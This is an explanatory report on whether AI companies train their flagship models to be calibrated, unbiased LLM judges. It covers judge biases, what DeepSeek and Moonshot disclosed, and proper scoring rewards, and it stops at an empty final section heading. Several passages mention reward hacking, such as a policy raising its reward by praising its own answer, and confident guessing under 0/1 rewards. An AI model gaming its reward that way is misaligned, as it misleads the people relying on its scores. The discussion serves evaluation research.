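# Will AI companies train their flagship models to be calibrated, unbiased judges?

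## What it would mean to train a flagship model as a judge

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Companies then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The same model can also grade answers, and researchers call a model in that role an LLM judge. Someone gives it a question, one or more answers and grading instructions, and it returns a score or a verdict. The answers may come from another model or from the judge itself.

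Models are attractive as judges because they can grade thousands of answers in the time a person needs for a few. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) notes that collecting human verdicts is often too slow and expensive. It is less clear whether the companies that build the strongest models will train their flagship models, meaning their main general-purpose ones, to judge well. Judging well takes several distinct qualities, and a model can have one without the others.

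### How a language model judges

In the simplest format, the judge sees one answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which instructs the judge to write out its reasoning and then rate the answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. For factual questions, the prompt may also include a reference answer, since the judge may not know the facts.

In pairwise judging, the model compares two answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints a widely copied prompt from MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chat assistants. Under this prompt, the judge must give a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or a tie. The prompt also includes instructions to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, because early judges reacted to all three.

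A third format uses a rubric, a written list of criteria. For questions in medicine and science, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per question and label each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A judge then grades the answer against the list, and each criterion's label determines its weight in the score.

Judges are mainly used to test models and to train them. Some tests check whether a model could help with a serious cyberattack or escape human oversight, and a judge's errors there mislead whoever reads the results. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a statistical method for checking how far such judges can be relied on. In training, the judge's score serves as the reward, so the next model learns the judge's errors.

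### Post-training and where the reward comes from

Post-training is all the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Lambert divides it into three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training pushes it towards answers that people like better. The newest kind is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems.

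In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces answers, each answer receives a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *RM-R1* (2025) used to train a reward model that reasons before it judges. GRPO draws several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If four answers score 9, 7, 6 and 6, the average is 7, so the update makes the first answer more likely, leaves the second about as likely as before, and makes the other two less likely. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference model.

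When no program can check an answer, a model has to score it. The older solution is a scalar reward model. Engineers take a language model, replace its text output with a single number, and train it on pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. Under the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer B to answer A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_B − r_A)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Only the gap between the scores matters, and a gap of about 0.85 in B's favour corresponds to a 70% chance that the person prefers B. Such a model usually gives no explanation for its scores, and *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out that the training data fix the model's criteria.

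A generative reward model writes an assessment, and the training program extracts the score from the text. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) names the LLM judge as the most common kind. Anyone can change its criteria by editing the prompt. But *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) needed one judge call for every answer at every step of GRPO, and these calls took up most of the running time. A batch of 64 prompts with eight answers each would take 512 calls. The paper suggests having an expensive model write the rubrics in advance and a cheaper one do the grading. So a company's strongest model is not the obvious choice of judge.

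### Seven raters out of ten

Suppose ten people read a question and two answers, and seven prefer answer B. Four judges given the same pair might return the following.

| Judge | Output with A shown first | Output with B shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | B is better | B is better |
| Calibrated | 90% that most people prefer B | 90% that most people prefer B |
| Distributional | 70% of people prefer B | 70% of people prefer B |
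| Position-biased | B is better | A is better |

The plain judge gives only the majority's answer, so its output is the same whether the vote was seven to three or ten to nothing.

The calibrated judge attaches a probability to a claim that is true or false, here that most people in the wider population prefer B. Its 90% is sensible, since someone with no prior view of the split who saw seven votes out of ten for B should put that chance at about 89%. One pair isn't enough to tell whether a judge is calibrated. You would have to collect all the judgments to which it gave 90% and see whether about nine in ten are correct. A judge that knew less might give 60% for the same pair and also be perfectly calibrated.

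The distributional judge predicts how people divide, which is a different task from the other judge's, so its 70% doesn't conflict with the other's 90%. But grading one judge as if it were the other gives misleading results, a problem that Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) described in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. If a judge gives the majority's favourite 70% for every pair that divides people seven to three, it describes the raters perfectly. Scored against majority verdicts, however, it has 70% confidence and 100% accuracy, which looks like a calibration error of 30 points. Baan and colleagues confirmed the effect on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled how each of several thousand pairs of sentences relate. A hypothetical classifier given the true human split had an average calibration error of 0.25, so it looked worse than an ordinary trained classifier,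 which had 0.14.

The solution is to score the probability against individual raters. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the target as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers B, and shows that a judge that gets this right for every pair is calibrated. But a calibrated judge can still be wrong about individual pairs. If B collects 70% of all votes across a large set of pairs, a judge that returns 70% for every pair is calibrated but gives no information about how the pairs differ.

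Ten votes also make an imprecise target. If people were evenly divided, seven or more out of ten would still choose B about one time in six. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) notes that when the creators of ChaosNLI collected 100 labels per item, the majority label changed for 25% of the items from one source and 32% of those from another. These rates are higher than for ordinary data because the creators had picked items on which the first few raters were split, but those are the items for which a distributional judge is useful.

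The position-biased judge in the table favours whichever answer comes second. Asking it for probabilities does not remove this bias, and can hide it. If the correct probability for B is 70%, a judge that gives 80% when B comes second and 60% when B comes first is right on average, but each output is ten points off. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* treats every such bias as miscalibration within a group. For example, a judge may be too confident about longer answers, or about answers from its own model family, and offset this by being underconfident elsewhere. So a judge can pass an overall calibration check and still be biased. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that, among eight models that output probabilities, the better calibrated ones were not less biased.

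### Doubt about a fact and disagreement among people

A judge's 70% can also reflect either its uncertainty about a fact or a difference in people's preferences. If two answers give different years for the same treaty, a judge that is unsure of the date might return 70% for B. If the answers are two condolence letters, one warm and one formal, and seven in ten people prefer the warm one, a judge that is certain of that split also returns 70% for the warm letter.

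Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two cases. Epistemic uncertainty is the judge's own ignorance, and more information reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty is real disagreement in the pool of raters, and no amount of further labelling makes it go away. The two add up to the total:

total uncertainty = expected disagreement among raters + what one more vote would reveal about the split

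With the letters, the judge is sure of a seven-to-three split, so the first term accounts for the whole total. With the treaty, everyone who looks up the date will agree, but the judge doesn't know on which answer, so the first term is zero and the second accounts for the whole total. The total is about 0.88 bits in both cases, and a reader who sees only "70%" cannot tell which case it is.

Someone should look up the treaty, but there is nothing to look up about the letters. In Lail's phrase, "disagreement is not error", and a reward that pushed the judge towards a firm verdict on the letters would train it to ignore three people in ten.

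A judge would be more useful if it could report a split and, separately, how sure it is of that split. Lail tested this by having OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra read descriptions of 500 loaded three-sided dice, predict how 100 rolls of each would fall, and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Its confidence averaged 91 when the description contained no information about the loading, but 15 when the description left almost no doubt about it and the predictions were nearly perfect. This is one model on one artificial task, but it is a reason not to take a judge's stated confidence at face value.

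### Four claims, and what would count as evidence

"AI companies will train their flagship models to be calibrated, unbiased judges" is therefore at least four forecasts:

1. Companies train flagship models to judge accurately, so that their verdicts match known answers or expert opinion.
2. They train them to attach calibrated probabilities to those verdicts.
3. They train them to resist known biases, such as those towards order, length, style and authorship.
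4. They train them to predict the spread of human opinion.

Any of these can happen without the others. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise measures the validity of a judge's verdicts separately from their robustness to bias, instead of summarizing the judge's reliability in one accuracy score.

For all four, the best public evidence would be a company's own account of how it trained a flagship, in a technical report or the system card released with the model. Tests by outsiders are weaker evidence because they show how a model behaves but not why. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance in five language models from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 in two models from 2024. Their test can't show whether the companies trained for this or whether it came with general improvement.

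A statement that the flagship's post-training included grading tasks, with a reward for the right verdict, would show that the company trained it to judge accurately. In-house use of the flagship as a judge would not show this, since any capable model can judge to some degree without special training.

Showing that a company trained for calibration takes more evidence. The company would have to report that it rewarded honest probabilities on judging tasks, ideally with a chart of stated probability against observed frequency and a note on whether "correct" meant agreeing with the majority of raters or with a random rater. Good calibration on quiz questions would be suggestive at most, because a model that gives accurate probabilities for its answers about capital cities may still give inaccurate ones when judging which of two essays is better. Outsiders also have trouble measuring calibration.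 *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of judges, left it out because most of the providers it covered do not release the token-level probabilities that calibration metrics require. Testers can still ask a model to write its probability as text, as Li and colleagues did.

Training counts as evidence of work on bias if it shows the model the same pair of answers in altered forms, such as in both orders or with one answer padded out, and penalises a changed verdict. Telling the judge in its prompt to ignore the order doesn't count, because that isn't training. Outsiders can measure bias as Lukassen and colleagues did, by counting the verdicts that flip after an irrelevant change and subtracting the number that flip when the same prompt is run twice. A claim that a model is unbiased also has to name the biases it covers, because the 2026 models that hardly reacted to order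 still reacted to an emotional tone.

The fourth claim is the easiest to mistake for the first. Lyu and colleagues stress that a judge can agree closely with average human ratings and still miss how far individuals differ. The fourth claim requires training on many separate human votes per item, or a published comparison with such votes. In *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained judges to match the distribution of human ratings, so the method exists. Simulated voters are a poor substitute. Li and colleagues taught their judges to predict the preferences of "raters" that were all one Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering under randomly drawn personas. A flagship trained that way would have learned to predict Gemini's simulation of human disagreement.

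A separate grading model, however good, would not make any of the four claims true. Companies have good reasons to build such models. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (2025) describes fine-tuned judges as often preferred to prompting a frontier model, because they perform better at a smaller size and are more resistant to common biases. By October 2026, several firms also sold typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. Lukassen and colleagues put the typical cost of a language-model judge at 37 times that of theirs. A company could get all the excellent judging it wants from such a model and never train its flagship to judge, so counting separate graders could mark the forecast as correct when it had failed.

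The quality of a grader also doesn't tell us much about the model it was built from. Perplexity's decision model is a version of the open model Qwen3.8-27B, fine-tuned to return probabilities. When Lukassen and colleagues added a false note that most people preferred the worse answer, the original Qwen model changed 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance, and Perplexity's version changed 26. The forecast is about the model a company releases as its flagship, so the evidence has to come from that model.

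## What AI companies have disclosed about training models to judge

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, have both described training a flagship to judge. The descriptions take up a few paragraphs in long technical reports and cover where the judge fits into training more than how well it judges. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not known to have published a comparable account of a current flagship.

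### DeepSeek-V3: a flagship tested as a judge

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company compared V3 with rival models on RewardBench, a test in which each item consists of a question, a better answer and a worse one. The judge has to pick the better answer, so guessing would score about 50%. These are some of the results, in percent:

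| Judge | Average | Reasoning | Safety | Hard chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, majority of six votes | 89.6 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 82.6 | 96.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 88.7 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 79.7 | 96.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.0 | 84.3 | 87.0 | 79.8 | 96.9 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 86.7 | 86.6 | 88.1 | 76.1 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 84.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 71.3 | 95.8 |
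| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 84.2 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 96.4 |

With one verdict per item, V3 scored slightly below the October version of Claude. When DeepSeek took the majority of six verdicts per item, V3 had the highest average in the comparison. The other models were scored on one verdict per item, so the table doesn't show whether V3 would still lead if the others had used majority voting too. Voting raised V3's score most on the reasoning items, by 4.9 points, and didn't change it on easy chat.

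DeepSeek also used the majority verdicts from these votes in training, as feedback on V3's own answers to open-ended questions. It describes this as a form of constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in which a model judges answers against written principles. DeepSeek says this markedly improved V3's performance in subjective evaluations but gives no figures.

Alongside the voting, DeepSeek built a separate reward model for answers that a fixed rule could not check. DeepSeek trained it from a fine-tuned version of V3, the flagship, on preference data that included the reasoning behind each score. DeepSeek says including the reasoning helps against reward hacking, in which the model being trained raises its reward without doing the task better. The V3 report is evidence that DeepSeek measured judging and found it useful, but it describes no training intended to make the released V3 a better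 judge.

DeepSeek could also have treated the six votes as a rough probability. If five of the six favoured answer B, that would suggest about an 83% chance that B was better, and DeepSeek could have checked how often such verdicts were right. It published only the accuracy of the majority vote. Even well-calibrated vote shares would have measured V3's confidence rather than disagreement among people, because all six votes came from V3.

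### Kimi K2: a critic that learns from checkable tasks

Moonshot went a step further with Kimi K2, which it released in July 2025. It wanted to apply reinforcement learning to tasks such as creative writing, where no program can check the answer, and so it had K2 grade K2's own work. The training loop ran as follows:

1. During supervised fine-tuning, Moonshot trained K2 on a mixture of public and in-house preference data, so that K2 could already judge when reinforcement learning began.
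2. K2 then wrote several answers to each prompt.
3. In the role of critic, K2 compared these answers in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranked them.
4. The ranking provided the reward.
5. In the same period K2 also worked on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Moonshot used the results of those checks to keep updating the critic.

In the last step, which is unusual, the critic learns from problems whose solutions a program can check. Suppose K2 writes eight solutions to a problem and the program finds that three are correct. The critic can then learn that those three deserved a high rank. The solutions come from the current version of K2, so the critic learns from the mistakes K2 is making now rather than an older model's. Moonshot expected the critic's judgment to improve on tasks that no program can check as well.

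That expectation is plausible but has not been tested publicly. Training a critic to notice a dropped minus sign may make it a more careful reader in general, or it may not improve its judgment of condolence letters at all. Moonshot's published evaluations of K2 cover coding, tool use, mathematics, general knowledge, long documents and open-ended chat, but none tests K2 as a judge, so outsiders cannot tell how much the fifth step helped.

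It is also unclear how much of this training reached the model Moonshot released. Moonshot describes K2 as judging its own outputs, but also mentions a "critic model" that it updates in step with the policy, the model that writes the responses. The released K2 has all of the critic's training if the two shared one set of weights throughout, but may have only the fine-tuning if the critic was a copy.

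The rubrics contain some protection against bias. Three core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, fluent and engaged conversation, and an objective tone without flattery, and Moonshot's data team added others for particular kinds of instruction. Two further rules forbid opening an answer with praise for the user or explaining in it why it is good. Moonshot wrote these two rules to stop reward hacking. They address a real weakness, because a judge might score an answer higher if it includes an argument for its own quality. But the rubrics only instruct the critic, and Moonshot doesn't report any training that penalised it for reacting to irrelevant features.

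Ranking eight answers by comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if each pair is run in both orders. Moonshot does not mention running both orders, so a tendency to favour the answer in one position could have biased the reward.

Moonshot does acknowledge one bias. Its rubrics penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong" and favour a single decisive answer, and the company warns that K2 may therefore overstate its certainty on ambiguous questions. The effect of such a preference can build up, as the training formula shows. For each answer in a group, the algorithm tries to shrink the quantity

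(r − r̄ − τ · log(π_new / π_old))²

where r is the answer's reward, r̄ is the group's average, π_old and π_new are the answer's probabilities before and after the update, and τ controls how cautious the update is. The quantity is zero when the new probability equals the old one multiplied by e^((r − r̄)/τ). Now suppose that τ is 1 and that the critic gives a confident answer 0.2 points more than an equally good answer with a caveat. If each update hit its target, it would multiply the odds of the confident version over the cautious one by e^0.2, or about 1.22. Ten such updates would multiply them by more than seven. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a small bias in a judge matters more when its scores are a reward than when they fill a leaderboard.

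*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) points out that Moonshot left a finer handling of calibrated uncertainty to future work. Moonshot raised the subject because its rubrics discouraged caveats in K2's answers, so the improvement it had in mind was in how the critic treats doubt in those answers, not in the calibration of the critic's own verdicts. A critic could learn to reward appropriate caveats and still be badly overconfident in its own judgments.

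### DeepSeek-V4: reinforcement learning for the judge itself

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is the clearest public statement so far that a company trains its main model to judge. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models. Instead, it prepared training data with rubrics and had a generative reward model evaluate the answers. It also trained this judge with reinforcement learning. The same network writes the answers and grades them, and training improves both abilities together.

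One set of weights both writes answers to users' requests and judges them. To judge an answer, the model reads the request, the answer and a rubric, reasons about the answer's quality, and returns a score. That score is the reward for writing, and a different signal rewards the judging. DeepSeek expects this to help because the model can judge with all the reasoning ability it has acquired as a writer. The company also reports that the method needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, whereas a scalar reward model needs a great many. One risk is that the model may have the same blind spots as a judge that it has as a writer.

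DeepSeek does not specify the signal that rewards the judging. It could be agreement with a human label or a reference score, or something else. The choice matters for calibration because, if the reward depends only on correct verdicts and not on honest probabilities, it does not train the judge to distinguish a verdict it is 55% sure of from one it is 95% sure of. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust but publishes no measurements to support this. V4's benchmark tables also omit the RewardBench comparison that DeepSeek published for V3, which is odd because DeepSeek had by then begun to train for the ability that RewardBench measures.

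There is one further gap between this training and the model that people use. DeepSeek describes the judge as part of specialist training, in which it trained separate models for domains such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. It then trained a single final model to imitate more than ten of these specialists, a process called on-policy distillation. The final model writes text, and training reduces the following total:

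w₁ · D(final model, specialist 1) + w₂ · D(final model, specialist 2) + …

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the final model's probabilities for each next token (roughly, a word) are from the specialist's, and each w is a weight that DeepSeek sets according to the specialist's importance. Since the comparison uses text that the final model produces, a skill is transferred directly only if the prompts call for it. DeepSeek does not report whether any of the prompts were grading tasks. If some were, the final model would have learned to grade as a specialist does. It would also have picked up the specialist's confidence in its verdicts, justified or not, because DeepSeek matches the full set of probabilities and not only the chosen token. If none were, the final model would have kept only as much of the grading skill as comes with general reasoning.

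Two other passages suggest that DeepSeek wants the released model to be able to judge. In its most compute-intensive set-up for mathematical proofs, the model generates informal solutions, checks them itself, and sends the ones that pass to an agent that writes formal proofs. The system scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. Good judging alone can't explain that score, because a strict program checks the final proof and rejects any errors the filter missed. But the filter presumably saves effort, and it would save more if the model were a better judge.

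The other passage concerns small decisions in DeepSeek's chatbot, such as whether a question needs a web search or how authoritative the sources should be. Companies usually give such decisions to a separate small model. DeepSeek trained V4 to make them itself in response to special markers, partly to avoid maintaining another model. These are judgments about requests, not answers, so they don't count towards the forecast. But DeepSeek did move work from a small specialised classifier into its flagship, for reasons that could also apply to grading.

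### Kimi K3: a judge that writes its own rubric

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), highlights reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding tasks but does not mention a judge. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, Moonshot used an agentic judge, meaning one that can work through several steps before deciding. The judge wrote a rubric and then ranked the candidate answers in a tournament of paired comparisons. Their one-sentence summary does not specify whether K3 itself was the judge.

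If the tournament is a knockout, eight answers need only seven matches, while comparing every pair takes 28. But a single wrong verdict eliminates an answer for good. A judge that picks the better of two answers 87% of the time, as V3 did on RewardBench, would carry the best of eight answers through all three rounds only about 66% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. They may well not be, because when the judge writes the rubric, a poor criterion affects every match and can help the same weak answer three times in a row.

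The launch announcement for Moonshot's Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026) includes a table with 35 rows of benchmark results, none of which tests K3 as a judge. Although Moonshot has a strong flagship of its own, it used a competitor's model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to grade every model, including K3, on a test of tool use called MCP Atlas. A company has good reason not to let its own model grade a comparison in which that model competes, so this choice is no sign that Moonshot distrusts K3's judgment.

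### Whether anyone measured calibration, bias or disagreement

Agnihotri and Kapoor surveyed the judges behind Kimi K2, Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4 and DeepSeek-GRM, an earlier research model from DeepSeek, and found that none of the reports state whether the judge's scores are calibrated. Both researchers work for FuturixAI, which builds a decision model designed to give calibrated probabilities, so they have an interest in finding this gap. But DeepSeek's description of V4's judge and Moonshot's description of K2's support their finding, since neither includes a calibration error or a chart comparing stated probabilities with observed frequencies.

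Measuring a judge's calibration is not especially difficult. Agnihotri and Kapoor used their own judge as the reward for training a small model on mathematics. They logged the judge's probabilities for 25,600 of the answers the small model wrote during training, compared these probabilities with an answer key the judge never saw, and found an average calibration error of 0.074. DeepSeek and Moonshot train on large numbers of problems with known answers, so they could run the same check on their own judges, and may have done so privately.

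Engineers use the word "calibrate" for several things, which is partly why these documents are hard to interpret. Moonshot writes that K2's critic "recalibrates" its standards as the policy improves, meaning that the critic keeps up with new kinds of answer. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting frontier models for national use, describes rewards calibrated against the preferences of subject-matter experts, meaning that the developers adjust the judge's prompt, rubric or underlying model until its scores reflect those preferences. Neither use implies that the judgments a model makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

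*Thomson* describes a quality check that DeepSeek and Moonshot do not mention. A judge may give the same answer different scores on different runs, so some of the spread in scores within a group of answers is noise. The developers therefore compare the spread between different answers with the spread between repeated scores of the same answer. If three answers deserve 6, 7 and 8, but the score for any one of them moves by two points from run to run, GRPO would often reinforce the wrong one. The check is an easy way to reject a judge that is too noisy to train with. It can't detect bias, because a judge that always prefers longer answers would easily pass.

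If anything, the choices these companies describe are evidence against the part of the forecast about the spread of human opinion. K2's ranking uses plain paired verdicts, which don't record how closely people are split. DeepSeek says an advantage of V4's judge is that it needs little human annotation. A company could still collect many votes on a few items, but neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot describes doing so.

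### OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta

All the frontier judges that Agnihotri and Kapoor discuss in detail come from DeepSeek and Moonshot. The public does not know whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta include grading tasks in the post-training of their flagship models, or what reward a correct verdict earns. Nor does it know whether these companies train the models to state probabilities for their verdicts, show them each pair of answers in both orders, or keep individual human votes rather than only the majority. A Google-led research group has trained judges for calibration, but that research does not show how Google trained Gemini.

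Other companies' reports contain some indirect evidence. In DeepSeek's RewardBench results, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the June version by 4.5 points, while the May, August and November versions of GPT-4o scored 84.7, 86.7 and 84.6. If OpenAI was working on GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge that year, it did not produce a steady gain on this test. Anthropic's improvement could have come from deliberately training the model to judge or from making it better in general. These models are now two years old, so the results are weak evidence about current practice.

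The same reports show that developers often use closed models as graders. DeepSeek had GPT-4 Turbo compare V3's open-ended answers with those of other models. When Moonshot tested whether K2 kept to the documents it was given, one benchmark used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges, and another used OpenAI's o3-mini. Developers would have used these models whether or not the companies behind them had trained them to judge, because the models were among the most capable available at the time.

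The closed companies' silence is weak evidence about whether they train their flagship models to judge. DeepSeek described how it trained V4's judge in a single paragraph, and without that paragraph outsiders would have no reason to think V4 had received such training. Companies that keep their methods secret would routinely leave such a paragraph out. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a given company trains its flagship to judge, and a company that does so has a 10% chance of disclosing it. Hearing nothing would then lower the estimate from 50% to about 47%.

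### The record against the four claims

| Flagship | Accurate verdicts | Calibrated probabilities | Resistance to bias | Spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Tested, but no training disclosed | Nothing disclosed | Nothing disclosed | Nothing disclosed |
| Kimi K2 | Trained on preference data, with a critic updated on checkable tasks | Nothing disclosed | Rubrics against flattery and self-praise, no training | Nothing disclosed |
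| DeepSeek-V4 | Trained by reinforcement learning before distillation | Nothing disclosed | Nothing disclosed | Nothing disclosed |
| Kimi K3 | Judge used in training, perhaps K3 itself | No calibration reported | No evidence found | No evidence found |
| Closed flagships | No evidence found | No evidence found | No evidence found | No evidence found |

Only the claim about accuracy has documentary support, from two companies whose models trail the best closed ones. Their documents show what the companies trained but not how well the training worked. Outsiders could partly fill this gap, because DeepSeek has published the weights of both V3 and V4. Anyone with enough computing power could give the two models the same pairs of answers, in both orders, and ask for a probability each time. If V4 improved on V3 more at judging than at comparable reasoning tasks, that would suggest that the judge's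 training survived distillation.

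## Which training rewards make a judge state honest probabilities

DeepSeek did not publish the reward it used to train V4's judge. Some rewards push a judge towards certainty even when people disagree, while others are highest when the judge's stated probabilities match the true split of opinion.

### Rewarding the verdict

The usual reward doesn't depend on the probabilities a judge states. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant method, in which the judge reasons, gives a verdict, and earns 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

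Take a pair of answers for which 70% of raters prefer B, and let each label be the vote of one randomly chosen rater. A judge that always answers B earns 0.70 on average. A judge that answers B 70% of the time, so that its verdicts mirror the votes, earns only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. More generally, if a share q of raters prefer B and the judge answers B with probability a, the expected reward is

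(1 − q) + a · (2q − 1)

This is linear in a, so the best policy is always to answer B every time if most raters prefer B, and A every time if most prefer A. A pair that divides raters 51 to 49 has the same best policy as a pair on which everyone agrees. If the company uses majority labels instead of single votes, the training data doesn't include the split at all.

A judge trained this way could still write a probability next to its verdict, but the reward would not depend on it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a 0-or-1 reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-founded answer, which encourages confident guessing.

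*SanSi* (2026) describes a small fix that subtracts from the reward the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. Suppose B is correct 70% of the time, but the model gives it a 90% chance. Choosing B earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average, and choosing A earns 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2, so training moves probability from B to A. Once the model gives B a 70% chance, both averages are zero and training stops moving the probability. On average, this has the same effect as training on the Brier score, an old measure of the accuracy of weather forecasts.

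### The Brier reward

Here the judge states a probability p that a rater prefers B. The reward is 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the rater prefers B and 0 otherwise.

If 70% of raters prefer B, a judge that states a probability of 0.7 for B gets a reward of 0.91 when the rater picks B and 0.51 when the rater picks A, for an average of 0.79. Stating 0.9 gets 0.75 on average, and stating 1.0 gets 0.70.

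The general case takes two steps. Averaged over raters, (p − y)² equals p² − 2pq + q, because y² is the same as y and the average of y is q. That expression can be rearranged as (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which gives

expected reward = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The judge controls only the last term, which is zero when p = q and lowers the average score otherwise. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, meaning that stating the true probability gives a higher average score than stating any other.

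The square is essential. Without it, the reward would be 1 − |p − y|, whose expected value is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), again a straight line in p. When q is 0.7, stating 0.7 would earn 0.58 and stating 1.0 would earn 0.70, the same as under the verdict reward.

The trainer never needs to know q, since the formula uses only individual votes. But the incentive is weak close to the right answer, so fine calibration takes far more votes than correcting gross overconfidence. If q is 70%, stating 80% instead lowers the average reward by just 0.01, and it would take about 340 votes on similar pairs for that difference to reach twice its standard error. If the judge stated 100%, it would take about 37.

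### The logarithmic reward

The logarithmic reward is log p if the rater prefers B and log(1 − p) if the rater prefers A. Its expected value is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p), and the slope of that with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). The slope is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it, so the expected reward is again highest at p = q.

A judge that stated 100% and was wrong would receive a reward of minus infinity. To prevent this, Li and colleagues clip the probability to the range 0.001 to 0.999 before scoring it. If 70% of raters favor B, the expected rewards, using natural logarithms, are as follows.

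| Stated probability for B | Brier reward | Clipped logarithmic reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.79 | −0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | −0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | −1.39 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | −2.07 |

The Brier and logarithmic rewards are both highest on average when the judge states its honest probability, but the logarithmic reward penalizes confident errors much more. If the rater picks A, a judge that gave B 99% loses 0.17 more under the Brier reward than one that gave B 90%, and 2.30 more under the logarithmic reward. The larger penalty is useful when the difference between a 1% risk and a 0.1% risk matters, as it may in a safety test. But it also means that a few votes can dominate a training update, and Li and colleagues suspect that this makes training less stable.

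*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to forecast events, shows that the score stops being proper if the trainer only puts a floor under the probability the judge gave to the actual outcome. With a floor of 0.1%, a judge whose real estimate is 99.95% scores better on average by stating 100%, because the floor limits the penalty if the event doesn't happen. Clipping stated probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9% removes that gain, but every statement from 99.9% to 100% then gets the same score.

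When a model chooses an answer and also states its confidence in it, Damani and colleagues give it 1 point if the answer is correct and, in either case, subtract the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the answer has a chance c of being right and the model states c honestly, the total averages c − c(1 − c), or c². This rises with c, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

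The logarithmic score does not have this guarantee. An honest 50% guess would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0. A judge comparing two answers can't exploit this, because rejecting one means choosing the other. But a judge asked to find the first mistake in a twenty-step solution could earn more by naming a step it knows is sound and reporting 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded score such as Brier.

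### Probabilities written as text

A flagship model normally writes its probability as text, perhaps after several paragraphs of reasoning. It might write a different number each time, or no usable number. Li and colleagues extended the theory to cover these cases.

In their set-up, a program searches the judge's output for a number. If it finds none, the Brier reward is 0 and the logarithmic reward is log 0.001, or about −6.9. Either value equals the lowest reward that a readable probability can earn. Let s be the chance that the output is readable, and let m and v be the mean and variance of the numbers the judge writes over repeated attempts at the same pair. The expected Brier reward is then

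s · [1 − q(1 − q) − (m − q)² − v]

This is largest when s = 1, m = q and v = 0. The judge then always writes a readable number, its average for a given pair equals the true share of raters who prefer B, and its number for that pair never varies. If 70% of raters prefer B, a judge that alternates between 60% and 80% loses 0.01 even though its average is right. A judge whose output is unreadable 5% of the time loses about 0.04, about as much as a judge that is always 20 percentage points off.

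The constant 1 in the Brier reward made no difference earlier, but it matters here because an unreadable answer earns 0. Without the constant, an honest answer of 70% would earn −0.21 on average, so the judge would earn more by writing nonsense.

Li and colleagues prove the same result for the logarithmic reward, apart from the effect of clipping. The proof holds whatever reasoning comes before the final number, because the reward depends only on that number. But it assumes unlimited votes and a model that can produce the right number for every pair. It shows which judge would get the highest reward, without guaranteeing that training will find that judge.

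### How the training algorithm can undo the reward

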